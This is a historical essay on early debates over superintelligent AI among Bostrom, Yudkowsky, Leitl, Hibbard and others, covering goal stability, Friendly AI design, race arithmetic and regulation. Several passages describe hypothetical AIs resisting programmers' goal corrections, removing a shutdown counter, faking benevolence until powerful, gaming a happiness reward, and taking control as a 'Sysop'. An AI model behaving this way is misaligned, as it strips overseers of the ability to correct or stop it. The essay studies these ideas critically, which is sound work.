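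The question came up again in February 1999, after Bostrom had announced a *Transhumanist FAQ* and members began proposing additions. Brown worried that an AI told not to harm humans might extend the rule to all living things and blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. He thought that a superintelligence would eventually decide that some of its fundamental values needed changing. Bostrom asked by what standard it would decide. He argued that it could drop a subgoal that no longer served its deeper goals, but would have no reason to give up its deepest goals unless it had a still deeper one. To prevent misreadings like the one Brown described, he suggested giving the superintelligence a desire to interpret its values as its creators had intended.

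Yudkowsky replied that an AI did not need any goals to begin with, and that superintelligences probably would not have goal systems. Bostrom thought Yudkowsky was confusing goals with emotions. Bostrom argued that a cold but shrewd military commander can do his job without feeling anything, but must know what he is trying to achieve.

On 3 March Bostrom gave a simplified example, a robot named RatioBot that moves around on a computer screen. It has two parts:

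- a list of possible states of its world, with a number beside each for that state's value;
- a module that simulates every sequence of ten moves and carries out the one leading to the state with the highest number.

A cleverer model, RatioBotII, also looks further ahead and sets itself subgoals, but the list stays the same. Bostrom meant the example to explain what he called fundamental values, but it also shows, more clearly than his earlier remarks about wicked geniuses, that intelligence and goals can vary independently. A programmer who improves the search makes the robot better at getting whatever scores highly on the list. If the programmer reverses the numbers, the robot will use the same search to pursue what it used to avoid.

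Yudkowsky said that human minds do not work this way, and Bostrom agreed. Yudkowsky argued that people's purposes are like factual beliefs, and change when they lose their justification. His own had gone from eating and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about the singularity, and finally to doing what was right. But a mind gives up an unjustified purpose only if it cares whether its purposes are justified. Yudkowsky did care, and this concern functioned as a fundamental value for him. RatioBot has no such concern, so a proof that its list was morally wrong would not change what it did next.

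But RatioBot does not rewrite its own code, so it cannot show whether a list of values would survive in a machine that does. Yudkowsky predicted that any facts, goals or reasoning methods people programmed into an AI would be wrong and that the AI would eventually replace them. Bostrom considered this an open question. He felt that with enough care people could probably avoid mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate humanity.

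Bostrom also asked how far Yudkowsky's indifference to human survival went. Yudkowsky had said that he would not let selfish, badly programmed AIs of less than human intelligence wipe out humanity. Bostrom did not want more intelligent AIs to do so either. Yudkowsky answered that he was content to let them decide. He would oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, but he expected that a mind intelligent enough to be sure it was not making a mistake would succeed anyway.

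Yudkowsky eventually adopted Bostrom's position in this argument. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published a list of claims that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny. The first is the "orthogonality thesis", the idea that intelligence can serve any compact goal and that AIs are not automatically nice.

### Den Otter and the first upload

Other Extropians opposed haste because they wanted to live. When Yudkowsky asked what anyone could gain by delaying the singularity, Hughes (1998) replied, "My life for starters." But he conceded that if there was no slow route to a friendly singularity, people who wanted to survive should take the fast one. Yudkowsky assured him that there was no slow route. He argued that as technology advanced, destroying the world would take fewer and fewer resources, until one person with nanotechnology could do it. He added that any group large enough to develop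 a way to prevent this would include someone who cheated.

In a September 1998 message that Yudkowsky quoted, den Otter said he wanted to reach superintelligence by gradually uploading and augmenting humans, not through AI. Yudkowsky replied that enhancement would take at least a decade, since it would have to begin in infancy, and that enhanced people would build AIs anyway, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one.

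In March 1999 Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had at most a 30% chance of "making it", with nanotechnological war likely before 2015 and a seed AI around 2020. Yudkowsky saw this as one more reason not to be picky, but den Otter concluded from the same figures that people should go to Mars and continue research on uploading there. Den Otter considered any superintelligence other than oneself an unacceptable threat, whether it began as a human or a program, because ordinary people could not predict it and would be entirely at its mercy. Den Otter therefore argued that a rational person would delay the singularity "at (almost?) any cost" until they could transcend themselves.

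Taken literally, this advice sets everyone against everyone else, since only one person can be first. By July den Otter was proposing to upload everybody in the project at the same time, and calling the AI route "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky replied that he expected nanotechnology in 2015, but thought uploading would not reach the average person until 2060, twenty years after it became possible. On that schedule, den Otter would have to prevent nanotechnological war for 45 years, keep Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40, and stop dictators and everyone on the list from uploading themselves for 20.

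In a longer reply on 28 July, Yudkowsky argued that uploads would be no safer than AIs even if they came in time. Human minds had not evolved to tolerate changes to their architecture, he wrote, so an upload that tried to make itself superintelligent might well go insane. He thought that whatever a person hoped to preserve had a better chance in a clean, simple AI, and that even from a selfish point of view he would rather trust an AI than himself. This was a fair objection to den Otter's faith in human minds, but Yudkowsky had even less evidence about the sanity of an AI that rewrote itself.

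Yudkowsky gave AIs a 10% chance of being benevolent at his most pessimistic, and gave den Otter a 1% chance of being among the first six people to upload at his most optimistic, so he concluded that working on AI was ten times better. Den Otter asked whether Yudkowsky would enter a machine that killed nine people out of ten and gave the tenth unprecedented bliss, and thought it more rational to look for better odds. He estimated that if thousands of people uploaded together, the chance of survival would be up to 50% for those taking part and probably above 10% for everyone else. He thought that in theory a group of almost any size could do this. Yudkowsky asked whether that meant uploading six million people at once and keeping them all equally intelligent, and put the probability of that at zero.

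Their main factual disagreement was about how likely people were to survive until uploading was possible. If the chance of benevolent AI is 10% and people have an even chance of surviving that long, uploading is the better choice when it has more than a 20% chance of going well. If their chance of surviving is only one in twenty, even perfectly safe uploading gives them a 5% chance at most, which is worse than AI's 10%. Den Otter argued on 1 August that nobody had fought a nuclear war in the fifty years since the technology appeared, and that most people would probably survive one. Den Otter also thought that many might survive an outbreak of self-copying machines, but that a malevolent AI would kill everyone. The odds also depended partly on what Yudkowsky himself did, den Otter added, because AI researchers who switched to human enhancement could make it the more likely route.

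Den Otter also thought that a superintelligence would seek survival and control whatever else it wanted, because it could achieve nothing without surviving. Yudkowsky replied that altruism, in the sense of doing what is right, was the default state of intelligence and that selfishness took extra work, but he would not rely on this. He asked why, if superintelligences wanted resources, none from an older galaxy had already consumed the Earth, and why, if they were kind, none had sent help. He could find no account of their motives that fitted the evidence, so he kept his estimate at 50%. Den Otter suggested that humans might be the first intelligent species.

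List members had demanded both precautions and speed by August 1999, about two years before *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how to design a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky was already using "friendly" in its ordinary sense, writing of a "friendly Singularity" in December 1998 and a "friendly SI" (superintelligence) in July 1999. But he told den Otter that the probability of a friendly superintelligence was "absolute", meaning that nobody could raise it.

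## Friendly AI as a project that had to finish first

By June 2001 Yudkowsky had decided that people could make a friendly superintelligence more likely after all. That month the Singularity Institute published his nearly book-length design for one, *Creating Friendly AI*. It opened with endorsements from Drexler and Goertzel. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

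Yudkowsky now counted an unfriendly superintelligence as a total loss for humanity, even if its builders kept it locked in a basement and communicated with it only through a text terminal. He also assumed the builders would get only one attempt, because an AI might reach superintelligence within weeks or hours of starting to improve itself. He compared this caution to that of a toll bridge's engineers, who should plan for ten times the expected traffic even though the people forecasting its income should plan for half.

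This changed what he wanted programmers to build but had little effect on how soon he wanted it built. He expected the safety work to take at most a tenth as many hours as the rest of the AI, and he thought waiting would make matters worse.

### Goals as guesses

Yudkowsky divided an AI's goals into supergoals, which it pursues for their own sake, and subgoals, which it pursues because they lead to a supergoal. Ordinary learning corrects a mistaken subgoal. For example, an AI with the goal of wetting a sponge will set the sponge on fire if it believes that fire makes sponges wet, but it will change its plan once it learns that water does.

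Supergoals are harder to correct. Suppose an AI has three of them, and its programmers realise that the third was a mistake and try to remove it. By the AI's present standards, a future in which it works towards all three goals is better than one in which it works towards only two, so it will stop the programmers if it can. Bostrom had argued in 1999 that a mind has no reason to give up its deepest goals, and had found this reassuring. Yudkowsky now treated it as a hazard, because he thought programmers were almost certain to make mistakes.

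His remedy was to have the AI treat its supergoals as guesses about something outside itself, called Friendliness, which its programmers knew more about than it did. He named this "external reference semantics". A programmer's remark then counts as evidence, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the weather. In his worked example, the AI is 90% sure that some action X is Friendly, and it imagines 100,000 possible cases:

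| | Programmer says "Friendly" | Programmer says "unFriendly" | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Chance that X is Friendly, after hearing this | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

One sentence from a programmer almost settles the question, whatever the AI thought before. Even a programmer's silence is mildly encouraging, since programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad than about something good.

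The AI also has a reason of its own to stay open to correction. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. In most decisions, the doubt about the description affects every option equally, so it doesn't change the choice. But if the AI cut itself off from its programmers, it would lose the chance to learn what the description had missed, so it should prefer to keep listening to them.

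Yudkowsky did not think this was enough. An AI might pursue whatever signal adjusted its goals, and he illustrated the danger with short dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. He patches it to care about his satisfaction with its goals, and it offers to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied. Yudkowsky therefore added "causal validity semantics", in which the AI regards its own code and goals as the product of its programmers' intentions and accepts that something may have gone wrong in between. In the last dialogue the AI still suspects that it should fill the universe with copies of the programmer, but it remembers having been wrong before and checks with him first.

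If this worked, Yudkowsky thought, any competent team would end up with much the same AI, and the team's moral opinions would carry no special weight. He was aiming for a mind at least as philosophically sophisticated as any human who had ever lived, and gave Martin Luther King as his example. But the AI would initially trust its programmers because they had told it that they were trustworthy. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular, but argued that it did no harm as long as the programmers really were reliable. He also thought the AI would need some correct moral content before it could find the rest for itself, so the programmers still had to get that initial content right.

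### A pause that could not last long

The design did include a brake, which Yudkowsky called "controlled ascent". A self-improving program would count its own improvements. A program that normally made 1,000 a day would stop trying to improve itself and call for help if it reached 50,000 without a programmer confirming that all was well. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down, and for AIs of intermediate ability he suggested an extra emergency switch at 51,050. He thought that every self-improving program, however primitive, should have such a counter, and noted that Eurisko's only protection had been its inability to take off.

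A more advanced AI might notice the switch and remove it, so the programmers would have to give it a reason to slow down that made sense given its own goals. They could then use the pause to finish any remaining work on Friendliness.

Yudkowsky wanted the pause to be short compared with the usual gaps between competing projects, because otherwise a team that ignored safety might overtake the one that had paused. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" for as long as it lasted. He also wanted the pause kept quiet if the public was likely to panic. If a team found itself in the middle of a takeoff, he wanted it to telephone the institute's "Friendship Evangelist", who should tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky.

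He had several reasons for expecting delay to make things worse. One was the race against nanotechnology, since he thought a Friendly AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than nanotechnology would do to make AI safe. Another was the steady growth of computing power. He reasoned that with the computers of 2001, only a brilliant researcher could build an AI, and such a person could probably make it Friendly. Faster machines would make AI easier to build without making Friendliness easier to understand. Eventually any good programmer might be able to build one, and later somebody might do it by accident.

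Very fast computers would also favour crude methods, such as breeding programs by trial and error, which he thought made Friendliness harder to achieve. A project that skipped the safety work would then have a real advantage. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in those conditions, but not a hundred. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI would be soon after computers first made AI possible.

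People can use the years of a delay to work on a problem in moral philosophy that a faster chip does not solve. The value of the delay depends on how much they would learn and how far they would fall behind.

### The race argument as a formula

The race argument is the claim that people who care about safety must finish first, because less careful builders or other dangerous technologies will not wait. The following formula is only an illustration, with invented figures, and Yudkowsky did not put it this way:

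P(good) = w × s + (1 − w) × r

Here *w* is the chance that the careful project finishes first, *s* is the chance that its AI is safe, and *r* is the chance that a rival's AI is safe. Suppose rivals are careless, so *r* is 0.05, and the careful project can either start building now or do two years of safety work first.

- Start now (w = 0.5, s = 0.8): 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425
- Wait two years (w = 0.3, s = 0.9): 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

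The extra work makes the project's own AI safer, but it makes a good outcome less likely because a rival has a better chance of winning. Even if the two years made the design perfectly safe, the chance of a good outcome would be only 0.335, so with these figures nothing the team could learn would justify the wait.

This conclusion depends heavily on the 0.8. If the present design has only a 10% chance of being safe and two years of work would raise that to 40%, starting now gives 0.075 and waiting gives 0.155. For the same values of *w* and *r*, a perfect design two years from now is worth waiting for if the present one has less than a 62% chance of being safe. Haste therefore looks safe to a team that is confident in its own design, and the team has no good way to check that confidence if, as Yudkowsky believed, it gets only one attempt.

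The choice also depends on how careful the rivals are. With the original figures, waiting becomes the better choice once *r* rises above 0.65, so a team that teaches its rivals about safety has less need to hurry. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade other projects to adopt his methods. If everyone slowed down together, the careful project would keep its even chance of finishing first. If *s* then rose to 0.9 and *r* to 0.1, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.50, better than starting now. Critics who wanted a general slowdown therefore had to show that someone could make the rivals slow down as well.

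### Leitl asks for a delay

Drafts of *Creating Friendly AI* were already circulating in April 2001, when Eugene Leitl objected to the whole project on the Extropians list. Leitl did not care what goals an AI had if it was powerful, growing exponentially and had an agenda of its own. He compared building one to letting children play Russian roulette. He thought a non-negligible chance of disaster was reason enough not to try, though he did not claim that disaster was certain. He agreed with Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had proposed giving up research on the most dangerous technologies, but asked for something more modest: "just hold the horses until we're ready."

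Yudkowsky replied on 30 April that people with an emotional intolerance of existential risk would make bad choices. They would prefer a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk to a certain 20% risk. The first option carries a total risk of

0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%,

which is nearly three times as high. He still thought that an attempt to stop AI would almost certainly fail and drive the research underground.

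Yudkowsky's arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on the figures he chose. If a failed attempt triples the danger, as he supposed, a slowdown is worth trying only if its chance of success is better than two in three. If a failed attempt would raise the risk only from 20% to 25%, a chance above one in five is enough. Leitl had asked for people to be better prepared, not for a world without risk. Yudkowsky's options did not include a delay that cut the danger from 20% to 10%.

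Yudkowsky said he would not agree to wait unless Leitl could explain why slowing down reduced risk in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it increased risk. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, asked how anyone would know when they were ready. Leitl answered on 1 May that he wanted to make people less vulnerable. He argued that hardware was improving much faster than programmers' ability to use it, so a growing amount of computing power was going unused. He thought AI was probably easier than uploading and might emerge explosively. When Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, pointed out that this assumed a sudden jump in software quality, Leitl readily admitted that it did.

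Leitl and Yudkowsky both worried that spare computing power could turn a modest advance in software into a catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to build a safe AI before too much spare power accumulated, whereas Leitl wanted nobody to build an AI while humans were still so easy to destroy.

### The proposed ban of June 2002

The two men were arguing about it again in June 2002, and were now discussing a ban on research into "critical" AI, meaning AI able to set off its own runaway growth. Leitl thought that such an AI would by default become a "Blight", after the malignant superintelligence in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and would kill everything around it as a side effect of its expansion. He thought nobody could promise to control it, because its growth would be too complex and unfamiliar for any human to foresee its course.

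Leitl's best argument was that Yudkowsky had to show his plan was safe, because he was proposing to change the conditions of life for everyone, at extreme risk. Leitl said he would trust no human being with the decision. He also told Yudkowsky that whether to build such an AI was a purely personal choice, and that how to enforce a ban on others was a separate question.

Yudkowsky replied that enforcement was "the crux of the entire issue". He still saw extinction as the only alternative to a singularity, so he did not consider refusing to build an AI a solution. He argued that the people most likely to obey a slowdown were those he most wanted to win. It would hold back university and nonprofit research before commercial research, commercial research before military research, and liberal democracies before rogue states.

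In *Creating Friendly AI* he had already made a similar case against relinquishment. He argued that humanity was not united enough to decide to give up a technology, as advocates said "we" should. Computing power would keep growing, and AI would come within reach of countries outside any agreement, then smaller factions, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He invited anyone who thought the world could give up advanced computers to start with nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

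In the formula's terms, Yudkowsky claimed that a slowdown would reduce *w* and leave *r* as low as before. This is plausible if the slowdown relies on conscience or public funding, because scrupulous people and universities would feel it first. It is less obvious if the slowdown comes from a law aimed at the owners of large computers, because that would also affect companies. He offered the order as a general rule, without giving examples of technologies that had followed it.

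The formula also helps explain why Yudkowsky would not treat his own participation as a separate choice. If he dropped out, *w* would fall to zero and the chance of a good outcome would be *r*. Taking part is better whenever *s* is greater than *r*, so anyone who thinks their own design is even slightly safer than the competition's has a reason to join the race, and every team can believe this about itself. The calculation also assumes that joining does not make the others hurry. Yudkowsky mentioned the objection that he was pouring fuel on the fire, but dismissed it, arguing that it made sense only if people could actually give up AI research.

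Yudkowsky repeatedly asked Leitl for an alternative. According to Yudkowsky, Leitl had once described one in an online chat. A small group of uploaded people would hold off on increasing their own intelligence until they had scanned a few million others and spread them around the solar system in suspension. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have enough computing power for this before somebody else used a fraction of it to build an AI. Leitl now said that he had no specific scenario, since he was "just a monkey", but that he disliked any in which a sudden singularity caught people while they were vulnerable.

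Leitl could not say how to stop everyone else from building an AI. This was a real weakness in his position, and Yudkowsky said that he would choose whichever scenario was detailed enough to examine. But the extra detail did not make Yudkowsky's plan safer, and he could only argue that his own AI would turn out well.

They also argued about how much power the AI should have. *Creating Friendly AI* speculated that a Friendly superintelligence might become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space, which would make it physically impossible to harm anyone without their consent. Leitl thought absolute enforcement was evil whatever the rules were. Yudkowsky saw no moral difference between making a gun fail and threatening the gunman with life in prison, except that making the gun fail worked better and frightened nobody. He said that the AI would decide in any case,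 and that a Friendly AI would recognise Leitl's argument if it was the better one, but this could reassure only someone who already believed the AI would be Friendly.

### Hibbard and the case for regulation

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that the researchers' ability was the main force already favouring safety. The most advanced projects would have the brightest people, who were also the most likely to handle Friendliness well. He thought a review board would help only if it was more competent than at least one of the leading projects, and even then it might do more harm than good by imposing its ideas on the others.

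He expected politicians to demand unbreakable rules like Asimov's. He thought they would probably ban an AI's ability to revise its goals as a loophole, although his method of correcting mistakes depended on it. He also doubted that inspectors could check what mattered. They could fairly easily verify that a self-copying machine encrypted its own blueprint, as one set of nanotechnology guidelines recommended, but not whether programmers had been honest with themselves. He compared regulation to a law requiring well-organised code, which would only make bad programmers write code that looked well organised. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the work.

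Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked this position in May 2003. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) called the neglect of politics by the Singularity Institute (SIAI) a fundamental error. Hibbard wrote that history showed the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals.

Hibbard argued that the owners of the most powerful AIs would choose the AIs' values. Researchers might have the important ideas and want to serve humanity, but they would publish those ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer, or a government might seize them, as he said had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars, and companies that owned them would choose profit, while governments would choose political and military power. Hibbard thought that only a strong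 public movement could force these owners to protect everyone else, through laws and an agency that monitored AI development. He pointed out that governments already regulated cars, household chemicals and pollution.

This is a strong objection to the claim that the best researchers would keep AI safe. The objection is that these researchers, though able and well-meaning, will not be in charge. Part of Yudkowsky's answer was about himself. He wrote on 10 May that the institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale at any price. But he controlled only his own choices, so this did not answer Hibbard's question about everyone else.

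His main answer was that Hibbard had misunderstood the danger, because few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose and an accident was more likely. Anyone who tried to build an AI devoted to profit would not understand enough to make it do even that, so people fighting over an AI's values were only "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He also found it hard to believe that someone who had mastered the subject would use it for anything so "small and mean". The argument about accidents is a serious reason to worry about incompetence, but the claim about those who master the subject is a guess about their character, and Hibbard's whole argument was that people should not have to rely on such guesses.

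Much of the disagreement came from different forecasts. Hibbard expected powerful AIs to develop close relations with huge numbers of people. If such systems improve gradually, a government can study their early failures and change the rules. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that goes "FOOM", or jumps rapidly to superintelligence. He said that if AIs turned out to be ordinary products with large social effects, he might dismiss the matter as normal politics.

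But Yudkowsky agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous. With enough computing power, he thought, people who did not understand AI might still produce one by brute force, and no amount of computing power would make it Friendly. That supports at least one kind of regulation, a limit on the largest computers. Inspectors could enforce it without a theory of Friendliness, and it would most restrict the builders he feared. Yudkowsky had rejected this in 2001 because he did not believe that anyone could halt the growth of computing power worldwide, though a partial limit might still have given the Friendly AI project more time.

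Hibbard also complained that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so that a wealthy organisation could interpret them as it pleased. Yudkowsky admitted that the theory was incomplete. He said he could not yet write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the problem well enough to have written them unaided. Asked about making someone build a Friendly AI against their will, he said there was "Not a chance." These were arguments against relying on regulation, but they also amounted to a damaging admission that nobody in the race, including the institute, yet had instructions that would reliably produce a safe AI.

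On 16 May Hibbard suggested that the people who taught young AIs should be well adjusted, and that the public should monitor and screen these teachers as it did people who controlled major weapons. Ten days later Yudkowsky asked for one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. He said every supporter of AI regulation had so far failed this challenge. Hibbard replied that he was arguing from the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and did not claim to have all the answers about how to regulate.

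Yudkowsky argued more successfully against the values that Hibbard wanted to give AIs. Hibbard had proposed rewarding an AI for human happiness, as shown in people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected on 29 May that an AI could satisfy this with a drug that induced euphoria, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The design would seem to work perfectly until the AI was powerful enough to replace people. A government that had made such a design compulsory might not have found the flaw in time. A private project in a hurry would have faced the same risk, because testing would not have revealed the flaw there either.

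In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard welcomed some improvements in the institute's newer account of friendliness but said that it still discounted politics before the singularity. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), he asked whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government action? In 2001 Yudkowsky had recommended "selective support", which meant speeding up the technology one preferred and persuading other projects to copy it, but this strategy did not provide for a rival who refused.

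### The institute in 2010

The institute had become more cautious by the end of the decade. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) warned that many kinds of AI might imitate benevolence until they were powerful enough to stop pretending, and that an AI might have to make a million changes to its own code without a single catastrophic error. The institute said it was too small to do all the necessary research and wanted to get others started. Its suggestions included work on keeping goals stable in a self-modifying program, emulating human brains safely and improving forecasting.

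The institute still doubted that governments could hold AI back. Yudkowsky and colleagues answered Joy's call for global restrictions by arguing that AI's benefits and the competitive advantages it offered would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce. This was milder than Yudkowsky's view in 2001, when he had called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility". The institute's main approach remained the promotion of Friendly AI, but the paper also recommended research on international cooperation, which might help to avoid an arms race won by whichever competitor was most willing to give up safety for speed.

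## Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002

The institute's caution in 2010 stemmed from a change of mind that Yudkowsky dated to late 2002. He described it in a series of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias in the autumn of 2008, later grouped under the title "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age". He referred to his younger selves by year, as Eliezer1997 or Eliezer2001, and criticized them at least as harshly as his critics had. In 1997 he thought that any superintelligence would be moral. By 2001 he wanted to build a Friendly AI in case this was wrong. Late in 2002 he concluded that his earlier design would have killed everyone.

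### A backup in case life was meaningless

Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 with a gap in his argument for ignoring the possibility that life had no meaning. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalled realising that some people might not want an AI to kill them even if life was meaningless. By his premises, nobody had to respect this wish, since nothing would be right in a meaningless universe. But these people had a reason to oppose his project and support one that would respect their wish, and that conflict could delay a superintelligence that would do the right thing if life did have a meaning.

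He also thought of Brian Atkins, whose money had started the Singularity Institute. Atkins would probably prefer not to die whatever the universe was like, and Yudkowsky did not want him to pay for something he would regret. Yudkowsky could not keep quiet, because he then believed that people should always be ready to have their thoughts broadcast to the world. He therefore started working out how to give an AI a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not find their own motives by pure logic.

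He considered this a small repair to a sound plan. He later thought that his reasons for making it hardly mattered, and that it was important because he now had to work out in technical detail how to put a morality into a program instead of leaving the problem to the machine. At the time, he was still confident. On its early website, quoted in the forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, the institute answered "Yes" to the question of whether minds built to its proposed design would be friendly to humanity, and added that it would not exist if it believed otherwise.

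In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the backup made it easier to admit his mistake but also slowed him down. He could concede a 10% chance that he had been wrong about morality, then a 20% chance, and adjust his arguments a little each time. He never had to rethink the strategy he had formed when he thought any superintelligence would be good enough. He gave up on an open-source project, but still expected the institute to begin coding as soon as it had enough money. He also still favoured scientific openness, and had not yet read about the dispute between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi over secrecy in the early work on the atomic bomb.

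### A process that steers

Yudkowsky credited his change of mind to the idea of an optimisation process. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he wrote that he had spent part of 2002 on the paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", thinking about the contrast between blind natural selection and human intelligence, which can look ahead. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether his AI design followed the human mind too closely. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too difficult to build, because the engineers would not understand it while building it. He later compared this reply to supposing that a flying machine needs feathers.

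Yudkowsky found a way past the problem while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that worked across time and forced a particular event to happen. If the effect forced C to happen, it also forced B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. The effect was not a mind and had not evolved, so he now had three examples to compare (human intelligence, natural selection and the effect in his story). He concluded that each of them squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

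A row of twenty coins, for example, can lie in 1,048,576 arrangements. A machine that turns them all heads up produces one arrangement and rules out the rest. A machine that turns them all tails up is just as powerful and works in the same way. Making either machine better at turning coins would not give it a reason to prefer the other's result.

Yudkowsky now thought of an AI as a machine that takes in information, predicts where each possible action would lead, scores the outcomes with a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number), and takes the action that leads to the highest score. Given the right function, such a machine would steer the future anywhere. Bostrom had described his RatioBot, which had essentially the same parts, to Yudkowsky in March 1999, but at the time Yudkowsky thought that superintelligences probably would not have goal systems at all.

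The fictional device seems to have persuaded Yudkowsky because it did not want anything. As long as he thought of intelligence as "achieving goals", he could still imagine a machine wise enough to judge its goals, or one that realised they were not what its programmers had meant. Neither idea made sense when he applied it to a physical effect.

A more intelligent machine cannot be expected to correct its own values because, as Bostrom had argued in 1999, it could judge them only by the values it already has. It might learn to predict human moral judgements perfectly, but it would use that knowledge to get whatever its utility function scores highest.

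Yudkowsky then reexamined his 1997 design and decided that it would certainly have wiped out humanity, and for nothing. The machine would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. One reader complained that he had not shown how this followed. The missing steps are probably that the machine was supposed to look for a self-justifying goal and, until it found one, would do best to collect things that help with almost any goal, such as computers and energy. If there was no such goal to find, it would go on collecting forever, and the design included no instruction to leave people alone.

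A commenter using the name Roko thought Yudkowsky had become too enthusiastic about the idea. Roko argued that many minds, including human ones, do not maximise a utility function, and that there was no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become maximisers. Roko's example was a program that switches forever between two states, A and B. No scoring of the two states explains why it keeps leaving both. Another reader answered that the program could be maximising a score for whole histories, with perfect alternation scoring highest. Roko replied that every possible agent is a maximiser in this sense, so knowing that something is a maximiser does not help predict what it will do.

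Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximisers of this kind and said that some problems in Friendly AI were hard to describe in these terms. "Still, the insight is the insight," he wrote. He was right that the insight did not depend on Roko's point. To give up the hope that intelligence brings good values, one need only accept that a powerful mind could pursue a bad goal and that its power would not correct that goal. But his claim that a particular design would definitely kill everyone requires more than this, because it depends on how that machine would behave.

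### Being the best project is not enough

*Creating Friendly AI* had already warned that an unfriendly superintelligence would mean a total loss, but Yudkowsky said he had not felt this could happen. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people but does not wear a seat belt. He had thought that if humanity survived nanotechnology, the singularity would turn out well, because a superintelligence would be too smart to be corrupted.

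Yudkowsky now rejected the race argument, which he admitted he had used himself. When he told AI researchers to work on safety, they answered that less careful projects would then beat them. He suspected that they could vividly imagine a rival's success in the headlines but not a mistake of their own that killed six billion people. He too had once judged his project by comparing it with its rivals. He now saw that he was "not being graded on a curve" and that even the best project in the world could still kill everyone.

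The formula from the 2001 version of the race shows the consequences. As before, *w* is the careful project's chance of finishing first, *s* is the chance that its AI is safe, and *r* is the chance that a rival's AI is safe. The figures are again invented. Suppose nobody understands the problem yet, so *s* and *r* are both 0.01, and two years of work would raise *s* to 0.10.

- Start now (w = 0.5, s = 0.01): 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01
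- Wait two years (w = 0.3, s = 0.10): 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037

Waiting is now nearly four times as good, although it reduces the project's chance of winning by as much as it did in the earlier example. The reason is easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

P(good) = r + w × (s − r)

When *s* equals *r*, the second part is zero, and it makes no difference who wins. The careful project can therefore trade almost any of its lead for a safer design. Even if two years of work left it with only a 1% chance of finishing first, the total would be 0.0109, slightly better than starting now.

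Yudkowsky lowered his estimate of *s*, but the logic of the race stayed the same. He had a good reason to lower it, since he had spent years defending a design that he now thought would have been fatal. But that was his 1997 design, and its flaws did not prove that the quite different design of 2001 would also fail.

Yudkowsky also drew a conclusion that does not follow so easily. He wrote that an argument could show an action to be the best available, and that taking the action could still kill you. One reader replied that this is true of every choice, and that all anyone can do is improve the odds. The reader is right that a 0.037 chance is better than a 0.01 chance, but when both are terrible there is reason to look for other options. Yudkowsky came to think that his mistake had been to keep comparing the plans he already had without asking whether any of them would work.

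He also doubted that safety improved by small steps. Vladimir Nesov compared the problem to guessing a 150-bit key, in a comment that Yudkowsky praised as the sort of thing he would have written himself. Someone who knows 100 of the bits still has about a quadrillion possibilities left. Ten more bits reduce this to about a trillion, which is still far too many to guess from. If safety is like this, a team gains almost nothing from last-minute precautions, and a rise in *s* from 0.01 to 0.10 is unlikely, because *s* stays near zero until the team understands nearly everything. Another commenter thought a range of better and worse outcomes more likely, and warned that a pass-or-fail attitude could do harm if safety did not work that way. If a partly safe AI would leave people partly better off, a careful team that waits for a complete solution may needlessly let a careless one win.

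Other readers of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, including Shane Legg, told Yudkowsky that such a cautious project would probably lose. Yvain, another commenter, suggested that he study safety until the last moment when he could still win. Yudkowsky answered that he was not much afraid of his rivals. He reasoned from his own past, which he admitted was only one data point. He thought that in 2000 he had been about as capable as a person could be while still rushing towards an unfriendly AI, and in 2002 about as capable as a person could be while still pursuing an imprecise one. He concluded that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would probably see the danger and slow down before they succeeded.

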